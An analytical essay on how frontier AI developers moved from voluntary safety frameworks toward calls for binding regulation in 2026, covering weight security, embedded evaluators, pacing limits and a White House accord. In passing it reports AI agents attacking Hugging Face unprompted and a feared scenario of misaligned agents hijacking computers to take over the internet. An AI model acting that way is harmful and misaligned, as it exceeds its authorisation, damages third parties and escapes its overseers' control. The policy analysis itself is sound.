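In February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards it had envisaged for its most capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its example was Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels on RAND's scale for the protection of model weights.

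SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions, which in practice means the best state intelligence services going after something they badly want. The argument Anthropic draws from RAND's view that this is not yet possible runs roughly as follows:

1. Some future model would be catastrophic in the hands of a hostile state.
2. A developer should therefore secure the weights against such states before it trains the model.
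3. No developer can do that alone.
4. A developer that follows the rule in step 2 must therefore stop, while rivals that never accepted the rule carry on.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry and kept for itself only those it thought it could achieve.

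Anthropic had not promised SL5 by name, and the illustration shows only that a company cannot provide the safeguard. Anthropic could still decline to train the model, but it cannot both keep training at the frontier and provide this level of security.

A law alone would not remove the limit. If Congress required SL5 tomorrow, every American developer would have to wait, so none would lose ground to another by waiting. But they would be no better at keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and would still need the government's help to do it.

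Karnofsky made a broader admission when Anthropic's new policy came out. He did not think that either the old version or the new one "could keep risks bound to low levels on a voluntary basis", though he was enthusiastic about the new one and expected it to reduce risk more effectively.

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Ya Libnan reports that experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers still formed an emergency review group. Even if Anthropic withholds the models that found the attack, it cannot replace the encryption that everyone else uses or stop another company's model from finding the same attack.

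### Why the company should not be the only judge

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators from outside organisations such as METR ongoing access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for others.

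Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Rivals need that verification as much as the public does, because a company is unlikely to slow down in exchange for a promise it cannot check.

OpenAI made the same commitment, but Mowshowitz finds that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies give evaluators some access, which he thinks does some good, but not full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic fit this description. This is a problem for the whole approach, because evaluators of the pace of development need to know how fast a company's research is going, which is among the things the company most wants to hide from competitors.

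Mowshowitz also doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them. He cites the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California, which shows that a legal document does not have to contain a company's real plans.

Speaking of a company's judgement as if everyone inside agreed can also be misleading. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their employers could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Ya Libnan reported that Amodei confirmed part of this. The employees know the models far better than any outsider does, though they may be wrong and "many" is vague. A published risk report normally gives the conclusion that the leadership accepted.

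### From blocking releases to limiting the pace

The developers' requests became more demanding between June and November, especially Amodei's. Amodei wrote in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". He wrote that the transparency laws and other measures Anthropic had supported until then "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

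Amodei calls an early law premature, but he now also says that politics allowed little beyond a weak one. Anthropic's earlier support for a weak law was therefore poor evidence that the company thought the law sufficient.

His June proposal, modelled on aviation regulation, has these elements:

- A qualified third party must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers.
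- The government may block or deter the deployment of a model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- The tester may be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers must meet strong security standards for their model weights, and should regularly hire or assign people to attack their own systems.
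- Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

Anthropic released a fuller legislative proposal with the essay and said it intended to back it with substantial money.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan in a September essay, which linked to the letter. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, three days before the essay appeared.

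By then Amodei no longer thought controlling releases was enough. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could exceed people's ability to understand and control the systems. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might use a persistent network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

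He gave no calculation for that forecast. Both of his concerns are about models still inside the company, so a regulator who tests a model only before its release would be too late to address either. The September plan therefore starts with evaluators inside the companies. After that, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

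#### What Amodei asked Congress for in November

The November essay turns much of this into an outline for legislation. The fullest short account of it is a Japanese article, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit the models, and every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.

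The remaining two principles deal with speed. A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and the authority could extend the wait. The authority could also stop a developer from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block is much wider than in June because it now covers training and internal use. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. That caution is sensible, since an official who could stop a training run could also favour a friendly company. But a careful process may take longer than the training run itself.

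#### What Altman and Brockman left open

A few hours later, OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. But according to A News, they also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

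Amodei's principles would mostly slow developers down until their safeguards caught up. Altman and Brockman go further in one respect, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. A developer with excellent safeguards could therefore still have a reason to stop.

They say that society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people, but InfoCom notes that they leave open how anyone would enforce those limits and what role governments might have. Without an institution to make that decision, the developers would make it by default. This gap is surprising because the company had called for mandatory national rules less than three months earlier.

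| Proposal, 2026 | Who would enforce it | What the enforcer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government, using outside tests | Block or deter deployment |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, followed by governments | Check and report on companies; support common limits |
| Amodei, November | A government authority | Block release, training or internal use; extend waiting periods |
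| Altman and Brockman, November | Left open | Left open |

### Where Google DeepMind and Meta stand

Google DeepMind supports common rules but has been less specific. Its co-founder, Demis Hassabis, backed the direction of Amodei's September essay. Ya Libnan reports that on 30 November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Almost any developer could accept that principle. Hassabis did not address the harder questions in his statement, which are what counts as control and who may stop a company that loses it.

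Meta is the exception among the four. In September, Zuckerberg rejected a common slowdown, relying on each company's own incentives to be careful. Those incentives would largely remove the worry about careless rivals if every developer responded to them, but his argument does not show that every developer will. Amodei worries about a developer for which they fail. Because the industry does not all share the admissions in this section, a law based on them would have to bind at least one company whose chief executive had rejected part of the reasoning.

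### The accord of 29 September

Meta did join its rivals in one accord, which Zuckerberg, Amodei, Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to implement internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

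The accord between the White House and major AI developers is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he was seeing. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules twenty days earlier, and in June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models.

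None of the signatories seems to have explained at the time why they accepted a voluntary text. Amodei said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for dealing with them was "still under discussion". In November he wrote that the accord had called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. InfoCom reports that he welcomed such initiatives but repeated that a single company's withdrawal could endanger the public. He appears to see the accord as useful but inadequate, and the two views are consistent. Signing it required little of him, and because Trump had rejected stricter rules, the alternative that autumn was probably no agreement.

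The accord's auditors are a weaker check than the testers in Amodei's November outline. Each company hires its own auditor, whereas the outline requires testers that are part of the government or licensed by it. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Embedded evaluators may have the same problem if the company chooses them.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would "aim to" have the board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates are an improvement, since outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but outsiders will learn much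 less about whether the minimum standards are any good, because the companies set them.

The signatories also accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This repeats the prototype argument, but a president who believes that companies are governing themselves has less reason to sign a law requiring these steps.

### The case that the prototype has done its job

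Anthropic can say that its leaders are doing what they promised in 2023. They tested safety rules on their own company, found where voluntary rules fail, and are now asking the government to take over.

The best evidence for this is the last of Amodei's five principles, a rule against training or deploying a model past a capability threshold without matching safeguards. This is the if-then commitment from Anthropic's first policy, with a government authority in place of the company. Anthropic dropped its own version in February because its rivals were not bound by one. If that was the real reason, the company should support a version that binds everyone, and its chief executive supported one nine months later.

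Anthropic is also trying parts of the law on itself, including embedded evaluators and a short version of the waiting period. This history fits the role Karnofsky had described for voluntary practices. He hoped legislators would treat them as the minimum if the political will to control AI turned out to be strong, and thought they might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak.

There is less evidence that the frameworks work as prototypes for the content of laws. Legislators should be able to learn from a successful prototype where to set the thresholds, but Amodei calls his text an "early outline" and refers to "certain capability thresholds", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI suggested a new yardstick instead of the ones in its own framework. After three years of frameworks, the companies seem to have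 learned a good deal about reporting and outside access, but much less about the point at which a model becomes too dangerous.

### The case that the critics were right and the work goes on

Mowshowitz considers Amodei's sentence about self-regulation conclusive, and critics who never trusted the frameworks can now quote the companies to support their view. They can also argue that people who believe what Amodei and Altman have written should stop building AI. Amodei answers that authoritarian states might build it first, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

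The waiting period gives critics their clearest evidence, because the voluntary and compulsory versions can be compared in days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would pass between the start of recursive self-improvement and a decisive level of capability.

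On Häggström's assumption, six waits of 14 days under the voluntary version would provide 84 extra days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the legal version might provide 360 to 540, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Both figures are probably too high, since developers could keep using older models for research while they waited.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and an experiment, so he does not claim it is enough. His reasoning also explains why a company would do less alone than it asks of everyone. Anthropic could lose its lead if it waited three months at every generation while its rivals continued. This defence works, but it makes the voluntary figure less useful to the public. If the length of the wait depends on what competition allows, people can learn something from it about Anthropic's competitors but very little about how long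 it takes to study a new model.

Asking for a law also carries little risk when the law is unlikely to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Amodei's commitments count against this suspicion. He has promised money for the June proposal, and ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports his statement that he will make advocating for such legislation a priority as chief executive. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting a bill after Congress had filled in the burdensome details.

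Some legislators think the details don't matter. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it sounds similar, but under their proposal somebody would still have to decide whether control is adequate, and they have not said who.

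### Whether binding rules suit the incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models businesses are adopting.

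The first half of this objection is fair, because an audit that costs the same for everyone burdens a small company more. The second half depends on whom the law covers. The June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power, and the November one only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small custom models would fall outside both. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and modify. If legislators exempt those models, they leave a danger unaddressed, and if they include them, Sacks's objection becomes much stronger.

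A limit on pace could help a leading company even if it cost nothing to obey. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could have written this to answer OpenAI's commercial worry or to protect a lead, so his motive cannot be inferred from the sentence.

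Amodei's record partly helps his case. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, an essay on the June proposal, saanyaojha observes that he made these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. That is right about 2023, when he called for compulsory tests while Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. But the essay omits 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic opposed state standards for the contents of safety plans and then supported laws based on disclosure. Even in 2023, Anthropic was one of a handful of frontier developers, so it was an incumbent relative to start-ups although it trailed OpenAI.

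Amodei's positions on liability and state law are better evidence of Anthropic's motives. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he would keep companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law, and would let states set stricter rules in most areas. A company using regulation as a shield would instead want compliance to protect it from lawsuits and federal law to override stricter state rules, and Anthropic could have asked for both.

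The plan's foreign measures look more convenient for Anthropic. Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and semiconductor equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. He argues that these measures would keep China from catching up while American developers slowed down. They would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and protect its product from imitation. If Congress passes the export controls but not the limits on American developers, the incumbents will benefit without having to slow down.
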